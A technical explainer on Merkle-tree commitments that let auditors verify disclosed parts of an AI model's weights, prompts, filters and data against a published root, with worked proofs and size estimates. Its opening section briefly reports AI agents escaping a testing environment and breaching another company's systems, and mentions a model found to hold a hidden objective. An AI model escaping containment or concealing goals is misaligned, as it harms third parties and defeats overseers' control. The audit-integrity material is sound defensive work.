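# Merkle-tree commitments to AI model weights and data for audits

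## What a Merkle-tree commitment is and why an audit might use one

A Merkle-tree commitment is a short value, typically 32 bytes, that a developer computes from all the parts of an AI system and publishes while keeping the parts themselves private. The developer can later show someone a single part, along with a small proof that it belonged to the system when the value was published. Cryptographers have used the technique for decades. An AI audit might use one because the auditor wants evidence about a particular model, but the company that built the model will not hand over all of its weights and data.

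Auditors may need information that developers have good reason to keep confidential. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims through "deep, secure access to non-public information", but accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) attribute companies' reluctance to grant access to concerns about trade secrets and privacy. They point out that outsiders have extracted training data and copied models' abilities using only ordinary query access. They also cite an auditing exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

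In practice, the developer tends to set the terms of an outside review. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that the material labs guard most closely can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

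A commitment addresses the risk that the model changes between meetings without the auditor knowing. If the developer has published the model's Merkle root beforehand, the auditor can check even a small disclosed portion of the model against it. The commitment does not determine how much the auditor gets to see.

### What a model consists of

A stored language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Files group these numbers into named arrays called tensors. For example, a listing by Ollama, a service that distributes open models, includes an 8,192 by 1,024 tensor called `blk.0.attn_k.weight`. The "0" identifies the layer. A model runs its layers in order, each transforming the output of the one before, and each layer has its own small set of tensors.

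The running example is a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, the same number of layers that Meta's Llama Team (2024) gives for its 70-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Its developer stores the weights in BF16, a number format that uses two bytes per weight, so the model takes up 140 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) arrives at the same figure for FP16, another two-byte format.

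Each of the 80 layers has nine tensors. Four are for attention, the step in which the model relates words to one another, three are for the larger calculation that follows, and two are short lists of scaling factors. The layers therefore contain 720 tensors. Three more bring the total to 723: the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, a final list of scaling factors, and the array that turns numbers back into text. With the dimensions of Meta's model, one layer takes up about 1.7 GB, a little over one percent of the whole.

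An AI system also includes things other than weights, such as the configuration file and the datasets. The configuration file holds the settings for running the model. The datasets are collections of records (documents, conversations, labelled examples) that the developer used for training or testing. Any of these things can be a component, meaning a part with its own place in the tree.

### Hashes and commitments

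The basic tool is the cryptographic hash function. It takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is a one-line settings file or 140 GB of weights. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the input gives an entirely different one. Cryptographers ask for three security properties:

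- Preimage resistance: given a hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash.

Collision resistance is the most demanding of these because the attacker can choose both inputs. Against a 256-bit hash, a brute-force search takes about 2^256 attempts to find a preimage but only about 2^128 to find a collision, which is still infeasible. Collisions do exist, since there are more possible inputs than hashes. The security of SHA-256 rests on the failure of attempts to find them, not on a mathematical proof.

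An audit needs collision resistance in particular, because the model's owner may be the one with something to hide. When people check a downloaded file against its hash, they usually trust whoever made the file and worry about a stranger tampering with it on the way. Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, likewise design their system against an attacker who alters a model or dataset after its owner has registered it. In an audit, a dishonest developer could try to prepare two models in advance that share a hash, one to show and one to use. Ruling this out takes collision resistance, because second-preimage resistance only covers attacks where the input to be matched is already fixed.

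A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the data, ρ is a random value and com is the published value. Opening the commitment means revealing the data and whatever else a checker needs to compare it with com. The scheme should be binding, which means the committing party cannot feasibly open the same commitment to two different pieces of data. It should also be hiding, which means nobody can learn anything about the data from the commitment alone.

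Luck and colleagues illustrate the need for both hiding and binding with an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to check the model's accuracy, and the insurer does not want competitors to see the model. Hiding lets the insurer publish a commitment without revealing the model. Binding prevents the insurer from passing the audit with one model and later claiming that a different one passed.

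A bare hash provides only part of this, because collision resistance makes it binding but it hides data poorly when the data is easy to guess. If a configuration file has a few dozen plausible versions, anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Preimage resistance doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that there are too many possible inputs to try. The usual remedy is to hash the data together with a secret random value, called a salt. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which applies SHA-256 commitments to model weights, relies on the random value for hiding and on collision resistance for binding.

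### From one hash to a tree

A Merkle tree extends the idea from one piece of data to many. Suppose there are four components: a configuration file A, two weight tensors B and C, and a dataset record D. The developer hashes each of them, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash remains. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, and leaving out the salts, the tree looks like this:

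```
                 root = H(H12 ‖ H34)
                /                   \
       H12 = H(H1 ‖ H2)       H34 = H(H3 ‖ H4)
         /         \            /         \
    H1 = H(A)  H2 = H(B)   H3 = H(C)  H4 = H(D)
```

The four hashes at the bottom are the leaves, and the one at the top is the root. The developer publishes only the root, which is the commitment. If anyone alters tensor C, H3 changes, which changes H34 and therefore the root.

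To show an auditor tensor C without sharing A, B or D, the developer sends C and an inclusion proof consisting of two hashes, H4 and H12. The auditor hashes C to get H3, hashes H3 and H4 together to get H34, then hashes H12 and H34 together and compares the result with the published root. To substitute a different tensor for C, the developer would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere on the path to the root, which collision resistance makes computationally infeasible to find.

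Merkle trees are named after Ralph Merkle, who devised them in the late 1970s. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, uses Merkle trees so that browsers and watchdogs can check a log without downloading all of it. Bitcoin uses one to summarise the transactions in each block.

A developer could instead use the simplest commitment, a single hash of everything. It is as short as a Merkle root and just as binding, but an auditor would need all 140 GB of the model to check any part of it, and the developer meant to withhold the full model. Ali and Cassioli add that a failed check doesn't show where the difference is. The result is the same mismatch whether one label was flipped in a training set of 100,000 rows or an entire layer was replaced.

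Alternatively, the developer could publish a flat list with a separate hash for every component. An auditor could then check one tensor using only that tensor and its entry in the list, but the list grows with the number of components. Publishing a single hash of the list would shorten the public value, but the auditor would then need the whole list for every check. With 32-byte hashes, the sizes for the example model and for a dataset of one billion records are as follows:

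| | Published for 723 tensors | Published for a billion records | Needed to check one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash of everything | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | The entire model or dataset |
| Flat list of hashes | About 23 KB | 32 GB | The part and its entry in the list |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | The part and at most 10 hashes (320 bytes) for a tensor, or 30 hashes (960 bytes) for a record |

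A Merkle tree offers little advantage for 723 tensors, because a list of their hashes takes up only 23 KB and is easy to publish. The tree becomes worthwhile once the developer also commits to training data or cuts large tensors into many smaller pieces. Doubling the number of components doubles the length of the list but adds only one hash to a proof, because proof length grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves.

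Researchers have already built Merkle trees over model weights. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking the computations of neural networks, sorts a model's tensors by name and makes each one a leaf. Ali and Cassioli also use one leaf per tensor, and register the root on a public blockchain. Their prototype detected every change they made to a model, as the construction guarantees if the code is correct. They tested only tiny models, with at most 80 tensors of 2 to 50 KB each.

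### Layer 40 and the March model

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model publishes a root in March, over a tree with one leaf for each tensor. Some months later, an auditor asks to see layer 40, with proof that it belongs to the model registered in March. The developer hands over the layer's nine tensors, about 1.7 GB, with at most ten hashes for each, which add less than 3 KB. The developer doesn't have to share the other 714 tensors. If the tensors and hashes reproduce the published root, the auditor knows that these are the weights the developer committed to in March, unchanged.

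An inclusion proof shows only that a part belongs to the committed model. It doesn't show that the committed model is the one in use, or that the model behaves as the developer claims. A developer could commit to one model in March, correctly open layer 40 of it, and serve customers another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the same gap for audits before release, where the auditor and the public later want to verify that the released system is the one the auditor examined. An auditor also learns little about the model's behavior from a correct layer 40. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system from one component in isolation. Even a test of the complete committed model can mislead. Luck and colleagues show that a developer who knows the test data beforehand can build a model that scores over 99% in the audit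 and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

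## Deciding what goes into the tree and in what form

The tree behind the March root covered only the 723 weight tensors, with one leaf for each. The developer could rewrite the system prompt, switch off a filter, and still match the published root. So the developer first has to list the system's components, then choose how much data to put in each leaf and exactly which bytes to hash.

### Listing the components

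One way to make the list is to follow a user's message through the system, note everything that can change the answer, and then add the data behind the weights. For most language models this gives seven kinds of component:

| Kind | What it contains | What an auditor cannot check if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight tensors | The 723 arrays of the running example | Whether any weight has changed |
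| Architecture and configuration | Number of layers and attention heads, numerical constants, sampling settings | Whether the same weights still go through the same calculation |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules that split text into numbered pieces | Whether the model still receives a test question as the same numbers |
| Adapters | Small extra arrays that modify the main weights | Whether the developer has retrained the model without touching its main weights |
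| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's message | Whether the instructions have changed since the audit |
| Safety filters | Separate models, word lists and thresholds that block inputs or outputs | Whether a refusal came from a filter that the developer has since loosened |
| Datasets | Training and test records | Any claim about what the model did or did not train on |

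Adapters are easy to overlook because they are small. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. In the running example, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) on the four attention matrices of every layer comes to about 66 million numbers, or 131 MB, which is less than a thousandth of the model's size. Yet it can repurpose the model while all 723 tensors still match the root. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, deals with this by naming the trainable parameters in advance. The finished model must then equal the initial one everywhere else.

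With the list made, the developer

1. writes an inventory of every component, with its name, kind and size, and files it with the configuration;
2. builds a separate Merkle tree, here a subtree, for each kind;
3. hashes the seven subtree roots together, in a fixed order, into the top root.

```
root = H( R_weights ‖ R_config ‖ R_tokenizer ‖ R_adapters
          ‖ R_prompts ‖ R_filters ‖ R_data )
```

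Separate subtrees help because the parts of the system change at different rates. A developer may revise the system prompt every week and the weights twice a year. Each revision needs a new top root, but the developer can give the auditor the seven subtree roots from before and after the change, 224 bytes per set. If only R_prompts differs, the auditor knows that the weights, filters and everything else are unchanged.

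A kind with no items should still have a slot in the tree. If the system uses no adapters, the developer puts an agreed value meaning "none" in that position. Otherwise, a developer who turns out to have used an adapter could reply that the commitment never covered adapters. The inventory serves a similar purpose inside each subtree. An inclusion proof shows that a tensor is in the tree, but not that there are no others. With the inventory, an auditor can see that layer 40 has nine tensors and not ten. But the developer writes the inventory, so if a filter is missing from both the inventory and the tree, the auditor can't detect the omission from the root and will find it only by comparing the inventory with the running system.

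### Two published layouts

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way for a developer to prove how a training run went. Before the run starts, the developer publishes one hash over three things:

```
h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w0) )
```

Here w0 is the set of weights before training. The architecture specification, arch_spec, is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists every layer's operations with their dimensions, the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), the number formats and rounding mode, the order in which processors add up their results, how to draw batches from the dataset, and the random seeds. When the developer also makes promises about the run, such as a ceiling on total computation, the formula includes the hash of those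 promises as a fourth part.

The developer commits to the dataset and the weights with Merkle trees, so it can open a single batch or layer, but commits to the specification with one plain hash. This suits the proposal because the specification stays private and enters only as a hidden input to a zero-knowledge proof, which discloses nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved. In an ordinary audit, a developer who wanted to show the auditor one setting, such as the rounding mode, would have to hand over the whole specification. Giving each field its own leaf in a tree would avoid this.

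The paper also has a small inconsistency in how it orders the roots. Its main definition puts the dataset root before the weights root, while the version with promises and the appendix that restates the formula put the weights first. The security argument works with either order, but a developer who coded one and an auditor who coded the other would compute unrelated hashes from identical data. In the same appendix, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept any encoding of the specification that has the right fields, so H(arch_spec) has no definite value until somebody picks an encoding.

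*TAO* covers a different stage, when a finished model answers a request. Its weights tree has the root r_w, and a second tree, with root r_g, covers the computation graph, meaning the list of operations that the model performs and the connections between them. The leaves are

```
weights:  H( canon(state_dict[k]) )                        for each tensor name k
graph:    H( canon(name, op, target, args, kwargs) )       for each operation
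```

where state_dict is the table of named tensors in PyTorch, the software library that runs the model, and canon turns its contents into bytes by a fixed rule. An operation might be one matrix multiplication. Its arguments identify the operations that feed into it, so the leaves record the wiring as well. The models in *TAO*'s experiments have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations each. For every answer, the party running the model then publishes

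```
C0 = H( r_w ‖ r_g ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ meta )
```

with x the input, y the output, and meta a record of the hardware type, software versions, number formats and the time allowed for a challenge.

A graph tree gives an auditor more information than a configuration file does, because the graph lists the model's operations. An entry such as "80 layers" in a configuration file leaves the details of those layers to the program that reads it. However, a new version of the library may break the same model down into different operations, which changes the root r_g even though the model is the same.

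To answer a request to see layer 40 of the March model, the developer needs something like r_w. The root of w0 wouldn't help, because most of the values in w0 were random and training has since overwritten them. Someone asking whether a certain book was in the training data needs the dataset root, which *TAO* doesn't have. Neither layout includes a system prompt or a safety filter, so a developer who copied either layout unchanged would leave the prompt and filter out of the audit.

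### How much to put in one leaf

A leaf is the smallest thing the developer can open. Anything that shares a leaf with the requested data goes to the auditor too. For the 140 GB model, the usual choices work out as follows:

| One leaf holds | Number of leaves | Smallest possible disclosure | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 64 KiB block | About 2.1 million | 32,768 weights, or four rows of a large attention matrix | 0.00005% |
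| A 10 MB chunk | About 14,000 | 5 million weights | 0.007% |
| A whole tensor | 723 | 16 KB for a list of scaling factors, 2.1 GB for the table that turns text into numbers | Up to 1.5% |
| A whole layer | 83 (80 layers and three other tensors) | 1.7 GB | 1.2% |

The choice of leaf size depends mainly on what the auditor will want to check, because small leaves add little overhead. Even with 2.1 million leaves, the leaf hashes take up only 68 MB, and each inclusion proof is only somewhat longer. To recompute what layer 40 does to an input, an auditor needs all nine of the layer's tensors whatever the leaf size, so with small leaves the developer opens more leaves to reveal the same data. To compare one attention matrix with an earlier version, the auditor needs only 134 MB, but a developer with whole-layer leaves would have to hand over the other 1.6 GB as well. For spot checks on randomly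 chosen weights, even a single tensor is more than the auditor needs.

*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025), a design for a blockchain whose participants earn rewards by training models, suggests leaves of about 10 MB, so a model of GPT-3's size would have some 70,000. Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, already uses much smaller pieces of roughly 64 KiB, according to the company's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm*. The hashes of those pieces become the leaves of Merkle trees, according to its *Hashing*. IETF's *XET* (2026), a draft internet standard, explains that the cuts between pieces depend on the file's content, so they mostly stay in place when someone edits the file. The system can then avoid storing the same piece twice.

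These trees would be less convenient for an auditor. Xet splits files at points determined by their content, so a piece can hold the end of one tensor and the beginning of the next. Xet also publishes the key for its keyed hash in its documentation, so the hashes don't hide anything.

Fixed-size chunks can also run across tensor boundaries. The 8,192 by 1,024 key matrix in each layer takes up 16.8 MB. If the developer treats the weights as one stream and cuts it every 10 MB, this matrix falls across two or three chunks, and opening them exposes parts of neighbouring tensors. Starting a new chunk at the beginning of every tensor avoids this and adds about 300 leaves across the whole model. The chunk size should also be a multiple of the size of one number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise this point about recorded network traffic, where checking a two-byte number that straddles two leaves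 requires opening both.

The developer can nest trees so that one commitment supports disclosures of different sizes. Chunks are the leaves, with a small tree over the chunks of each tensor, another over the tensors of each layer, and one over the layers. To disclose all of layer 40, the developer sends its tensors and one short proof. The auditor rebuilds the layer's hash from the tensors and uses the proof to check that hash against the root. The developer can also open a single chunk from the same tree.

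For datasets, the natural leaf is one record. If 10,000 customer conversations share a leaf, the developer can't show the auditor one of them without showing the other 9,999.

### Comparison with a signed list of files

Developers who release their models openly already have a standard for hashing them, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains a manifest, which lists the model's files with a hash for each, and a digital signature over the whole list. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The manifest can cover weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets together. Version 1.1.1 of the accompanying software, which the open-source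 signing project Sigstore maintains and documents in *model-signing 1.1.1*, signs pairs of file path and hash under version 1.0 of the signature format.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signed manifest over separate signatures because separately signed files can get out of sync. It also suggests computing a root hash of the manifest so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value. This root is effectively the hash of a flat list, so every check requires the whole list, which is practical when a model has only a few dozen files.

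Coarse entries force an audit to disclose more than it needs. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* (2024) hashes whole files with SHA-256 by default. It can also split files into shards, 1 GB each by default, to save time by hashing many at once. The documentation mentions hashing individual tensors only as a possible future addition. If the 70-billion-parameter model is stored in 30 files of about 4.7 GB each, checking layer 40 against a file manifest means handing over one or two whole files, up to 9.3 GB for a 1.7 GB layer. Using shards reduces this to between 2 and 4 GB, which still includes parts of other layers.

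The software skips git's version-control files, and the signer can exclude others. Excluding a README is harmless, but excluding the configuration would seriously weaken the audit, because changes to it would go undetected. An auditor who relies on a manifest therefore needs to know which files the signer excluded.

Still, a manifest is a good starting point for a developer who has one. The signature identifies who published the list, which a bare Merkle root doesn't do, and the developer can add a file containing the tensor-level root to the signed list. CoSAI notes that model hubs often serve a model in several file formats at once and that users should only have to check the files they use. But each format has its own hashes in the manifest, and comparing them won't show whether the formats contain the same weights.

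### Turning a tensor into bytes

Hash functions take bytes, and there are many ways to write the same tensor as bytes. Take a tensor called w that contains two BF16 numbers, 1.0 and −2.0. In safetensors, a common format for open models, a file begins with the length of a text header, followed by the header and then the numbers. Leaving out the length, here are two files that contain w:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,4]}}
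80 3F 00 C0

{"__metadata__":{"format":"pt"},"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,4]}}
80 3F 00 C0
```

The second header has an extra note about the software that saved the file. Both files load as the same two numbers, but their SHA-256 hashes are completely different. Repacking the 140 GB model from 30 files into 15 would also change every file hash without changing any weights. A developer who hashed the files in March and repacked them in April would fail a check in May, even though the weights were the same.

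Canonical serialization, a fixed rule for turning each component into bytes, prevents this. For a tensor, the developer ignores the file it came from and builds the input to the hash from the tensor itself. Leaving out salts, a workable rule for one chunk is

```
leaf = H( "tensor" ‖ name ‖ number type ‖ shape ‖ chunk number ‖ data )
```

with each field preceded by its length. The lengths are there because joining fields end to end is ambiguous. A field ending in "1" followed by one starting with "2" gives the same bytes as a field ending in "12" followed by one with nothing in front.

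Number type and shape belong in the hash because they determine what the data means. The two bytes that represent 1.0 in BF16 represent 1.875 in FP16, and the bytes of an 8,192 by 1,024 matrix can also be read as a 1,024 by 8,192 matrix. If the leaf covered only the data, a dishonest developer could open it under either reading, so the commitment would not bind the developer to a single matrix.

*TAO* hashes each tensor's raw bytes, number type, shape and stride, which is the distance in memory from one row or column to the next. PyTorch can transpose a matrix by changing its strides without moving the bytes. Two tensors with equal entries can therefore have different hashes if the program arranged them differently in memory. Copying each tensor into row-by-row order before hashing, and leaving out the stride, removes the problem.

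The tensors' names and order also need a rule. *TAO* sorts the tensors alphabetically but doesn't put the name into the leaf, so an auditor who receives the 312th leaf needs the full list of names to identify the tensor. Alphabetical order can also confuse people because it places layer 10 before layer 2, so layer 40 comes 36th among the 80 layers, not 41st. Su and colleagues put the position itself into each hash, as H(i ‖ X_i) for the i-th element. Including the name has a similar effect and is easier for a person to check, provided both sides use the same names. The tensor that Ollama lists as `blk.0.attn_k.weight` is called `model.layers.0.self_attn.k_proj.weight` in Hugging Face's files.

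A few details at the level of individual numbers can also break a match:

- Byte order. Most machines store 1.0 in BF16 as the bytes 80 3F, but some formats write 3F 80. The rule has to pick one.
- Tied weights. Some models use one array both to turn text into numbers and to turn numbers back into text. One program may save it once and another twice, under two names. The rule can require a single copy and a short entry that points the other name to it.
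- Negative zero. BF16 has two zeros, with different sign bits. A program that compares values will treat them as equal, but the hashes will differ.
- NaN, "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. BF16 has 254 bit patterns for it, and a program that compares values will find that a NaN doesn't even equal itself.

For zeros and NaNs, it is safest to hash the stored bits without passing them through software that might change them. A trained model shouldn't contain NaNs, so the developer can reject any tensor that has one. For text components such as the system prompt and the configuration, the developer hashes the exact file and keeps it, since even an editor changing the line endings will change the hash.

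Rules of this sort fail for some conversions. The converter that turns Hugging Face's Llama files into GGUF, the format Ollama uses, rearranges the rows of the query and key matrices to suit how Ollama does the calculation. The converted model gives the same answers, but its arrays are different. The developer can either undo the rearrangement before hashing or treat the GGUF files as a separate version.

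### Which precision to commit to

Rounding doesn't affect hashes of stored weights, because their bytes are fixed and give the same result on any machine. It becomes a problem when an auditor repeats a calculation and the hardware gives slightly different numbers.

Developers often train a model in one number format and serve it in a smaller one, a conversion called quantization. The 140 GB model shrinks to about 70 GB with 8 bits per weight, and to about 39 GB with 4 bits per weight and a 16-bit scale for each block of 32 weights. If the March root covers only the BF16 weights, it won't match the quantized weights on the servers.

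The simplest option is to build one tree for each version the developer releases. This fits CoSAI's advice that producers generate a new signature whenever they derive a model from another, including by quantization. Every check is then an exact comparison of bytes, but the roots alone don't show that two versions are related.

To connect the two, the developer can also commit to the conversion rule, which the auditor reruns on the leaves the developer opens. A simple rule takes each block of 32 weights, divides the largest absolute value by 7 to get a scale, divides every weight in the block by that scale, and rounds to a whole number. If the largest value is 0.875, the scale is 0.125. A weight of 0.25 then becomes 2, which represents 0.25 on the server. A weight of 0.3125 gives exactly 2.5, which becomes 2 if ties round to the nearest even number and 3 if they round away from zero. If the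 rule specifies how to round ties and what format the scale uses, the auditor can convert a 10 MB BF16 chunk and expect to match the corresponding 2.8 MB of the 4-bit version bit for bit. Chunk boundaries should fall at the same weights in both trees, and each chunk should contain only whole blocks.

Orlicki's *PoGO* checks a published 4-bit model against a commitment to the 32-bit weights. A participant who has trained a model publishes a Merkle root over the 32-bit weights and a hash of a 4-bit version, then releases the whole 4-bit version. For a model of GPT-3's size, the participant releases 87.5 GB instead of 700 GB. Later the protocol picks a 32-bit leaf at random. The participant has to open it, and the verifiers compare it with the matching region of the 4-bit model "up to rounding".

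Quantization discards information, which weakens the check. With the scale of 0.125 above, every weight from 0.1875 to 0.3125 becomes a 2, and more than six million 32-bit numbers lie in that range. Someone with only the 4-bit model could invent 32-bit weights within the right ranges, build a tree over them, and pass the comparison on every leaf. Orlicki concedes that one leaf is unlikely to expose a sophisticated forgery unless it affects many parameters, and suggests opening several. That would help catch a careless forger, but not one who kept every weight within the right range. *PoGO* separately requires the 4-bit model to perform better than its predecessor on test data, but this is evidence only about the 4-bit model.

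An auditor who has already tested the BF16 model can use the same comparison to check whether the 4-bit model on the servers comes from it. The comparison works in this direction because the rule gives exactly one 4-bit result for each BF16 chunk, so a match shows that this part of the 4-bit model is what the conversion should produce. The auditor has to choose which chunks the developer opens, and choose enough of them, because the rest remain unchecked.

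This works well when the conversion of a chunk depends only on that chunk, but many conversions depend on other data too. A rule that uses one scale for an entire tensor sets it from the largest value in the tensor, so the auditor must see the whole tensor or take the scale on trust. GPTQ, a popular 4-bit method, rounds each weight based on other weights in the matrix and on sample text that the developer runs through the model beforehand. To repeat that, an auditor would need whole matrices, the sample text and the model's intermediate values, far more than a developer who opens single chunks meant to disclose. A developer who uses such a method should publish a separate tree for the 4-bit version, and the auditor should run the tests on that version, since it is the one customers use.

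## Building and checking an inclusion proof

Once the developer has chosen the leaves and the bytes each one represents, building the tree takes a few lines of code. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a complete set of rules for public logs of website certificates that work equally well for tensors. Below, D is an ordered list of n components, each encoded as bytes. Positions start at 0, and D[a:b] means the components from position a up to, but not including, b.

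```
leaf(d)    = SHA256( 0x00 ‖ d )
node(l, r) = SHA256( 0x01 ‖ l ‖ r )

root(D):
    if n = 1: return leaf(D[0])
    k = largest power of two smaller than n
    return node( root(D[0:k]), root(D[k:n]) )

path(m, D):                            # sibling hashes for component m
    if n = 1: return empty list
    k = largest power of two smaller than n
    if m < k: return path(m, D[0:k])     followed by root(D[k:n])
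    else:     return path(m - k, D[k:n]) followed by root(D[0:k])
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 mark leaves and inner nodes, respectively. The four-component tree at the start has no such bytes, for simplicity, but a real tree needs them.

The number of components doesn't have to be a power of two. With 723 tensors, the first split puts 512 on the left and 211 on the right, the next splits the 211 into 128 and 83, and so on. Each of the first 512 tensors has a path of ten hashes, while the last tensor has only five.

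If implemented as written, `path` would rehash most of the model for every proof. A practical program stores all the hashes from the first pass. For 723 tensors, that is 1,445 hashes, or 46 KB. With 4 KiB blocks as leaves, the stored hashes would take up about 2.2 GB.

The auditor receives a component d and a list of hashes, and runs this:

```
verify(d, m, n, proof, published_root):
    if m ≥ n: reject
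    i = m;  last = n - 1
    r = leaf(d)
    for each hash p in proof:
        if last = 0: reject                        # too many hashes
        if i is odd or i = last:
            r = node(p, r)                         # sibling on the left
            while i is even and i > 0: halve i and last
        else:
            r = node(r, p)                         # sibling on the right
        halve i and last, rounding down
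    accept if last = 0 and r = published_root
```

Here `i` is the position of the current hash within its level. If `i` is odd, the hash is a right-hand child, so its sibling goes on the left. The variable `last` handles the right edge of an uneven tree, where a hash may have no sibling and moves up unchanged.

### An example with eight tensors

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash, the last three digits of p + 37a + 83b. For a leaf, p is 0, and a and b are the values in a two-number tensor. For an internal node, p is 1, and a and b are the hashes of its two children.

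```
                              711
                788                         838
         352           961           526           125
      194   231     932   572     434   849     914   582
     (3,1) (4,1)   (5,9) (2,6)   (5,3) (5,8)   (9,7) (9,3)
       0     1       2     3       4     5       6     7
```

The developer has published 711 and the auditor asks for tensor 5. The developer sends the tensor, (5, 8), and three hashes: 434, 125 and 788. The auditor then computes:

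```
leaf                0 + 37·5   + 83·8    =     849   →  849
434 on the left     1 + 37·434 + 83·849  =  86,526   →  526
125 on the right    1 + 37·526 + 83·125  =  29,838   →  838
788 on the left     1 + 37·788 + 83·838  =  98,711   →  711
```

The result matches the published root. The order of left and right at each level depends on whether the position is odd or even. Position 5 is odd, halving it and rounding down gives 2, which is even, and halving again gives 1, which is odd.

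Suppose the developer changes one number and sends (5, 7) with the same three hashes. The leaf becomes 766, and the values above it become 637, 945 and 592. All four are wrong, but the auditor can check only the last, which should be 711. The auditor can't tell from this failure whether the tensor, one of the hashes or the position was wrong. A harmless serialization mistake causes the same failure as a swapped weight, so the two sides should first compare the exact bytes they hashed.

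### How large the proofs are

A proof in a binary tree contains at most one hash per level, so its maximum size is the depth of the tree times 32 bytes. For n leaves, the depth is log2(n), rounded up. A tree with 128 children per node has far fewer levels, but its proofs are larger because the auditor needs the other 127 child hashes to recompute each node.

| One leaf holds | Number of leaves | Two children per node | 128 children per node |
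|---|---|---|---|
| A tensor | 723 | 10 levels, 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 2 levels, 132 hashes, 4.2 KB |
| A 1 MiB chunk | About 133,500 | 18 levels, 18 hashes, 576 bytes | 3 levels, 262 hashes, 8.4 KB |
| A 4 KiB block | About 34.2 million | 26 levels, 26 hashes, 832 bytes | 4 levels, 397 hashes, 12.7 KB |

The figures are maximums, and those for the wide tree hold if the developer fills each node before starting the next. A 576-byte proof is negligible next to a 1 MiB chunk, but an 832-byte proof for a 4 KiB block adds about a fifth to what the developer sends.

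Wide trees have fewer inner nodes to store and need fewer disk reads on the way up. Some designs, such as Verkle trees, also replace the hash at each node with a different kind of commitment that lets the developer open one child without listing the others. This makes the proofs short again, but most of these designs rely on elliptic curves, which have seemed much less secure since December 2026. For a model's weights, two children per node is the sensible default.

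### Why a false proof would need a collision

Suppose the developer opens the same position of the same root as both d and a different component d′, and both pass. The two checks go through the same number of hashes in the same left-right order, because m and n are the same, and both end at the published root.

If the inputs to the final hash differ between the two checks, the developer has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. If they are the same, both checks had the same running value one level down, and the same reasoning applies to the inputs there. Continuing down the tree leads either to a collision at some node or to two equal leaf hashes. Equal leaf hashes are also a collision, because 0x00 ‖ d and 0x00 ‖ d′ are different inputs.

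The toy hash is weak enough for this to happen. A developer who wants to pass off (5, 7) as tensor 5 can send 431 in place of 434. The leaf is then 766, and 1 + 37·431 + 83·766 = 79,526, which gives 526, the correct value for that node. Everything above the node also matches, so the auditor accepts the proof. This works because the pairs (434, 849) and (431, 766) have the same hash. Finding such a collision is infeasible with SHA-256.

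The argument holds even if the developer built the tree dishonestly. Whatever 32 bytes the developer publishes as the root, they can open each position in at most one way. But they may be unable to open some positions at all, for instance because a random value replaced a whole subtree. An auditor therefore has to count a missing opening as a failed check.

### Whether SHA-256 still holds

SHA-256 processes each block of input in 64 steps. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer steps and measure their progress by the number of steps they can break. An early tally, eHash's *SHA-256/224*, listed collision attacks on 21 steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit for practical collisions from 31 steps to 35. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then reached 38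 steps. The 39 in its title applies to the related function SHA-512.

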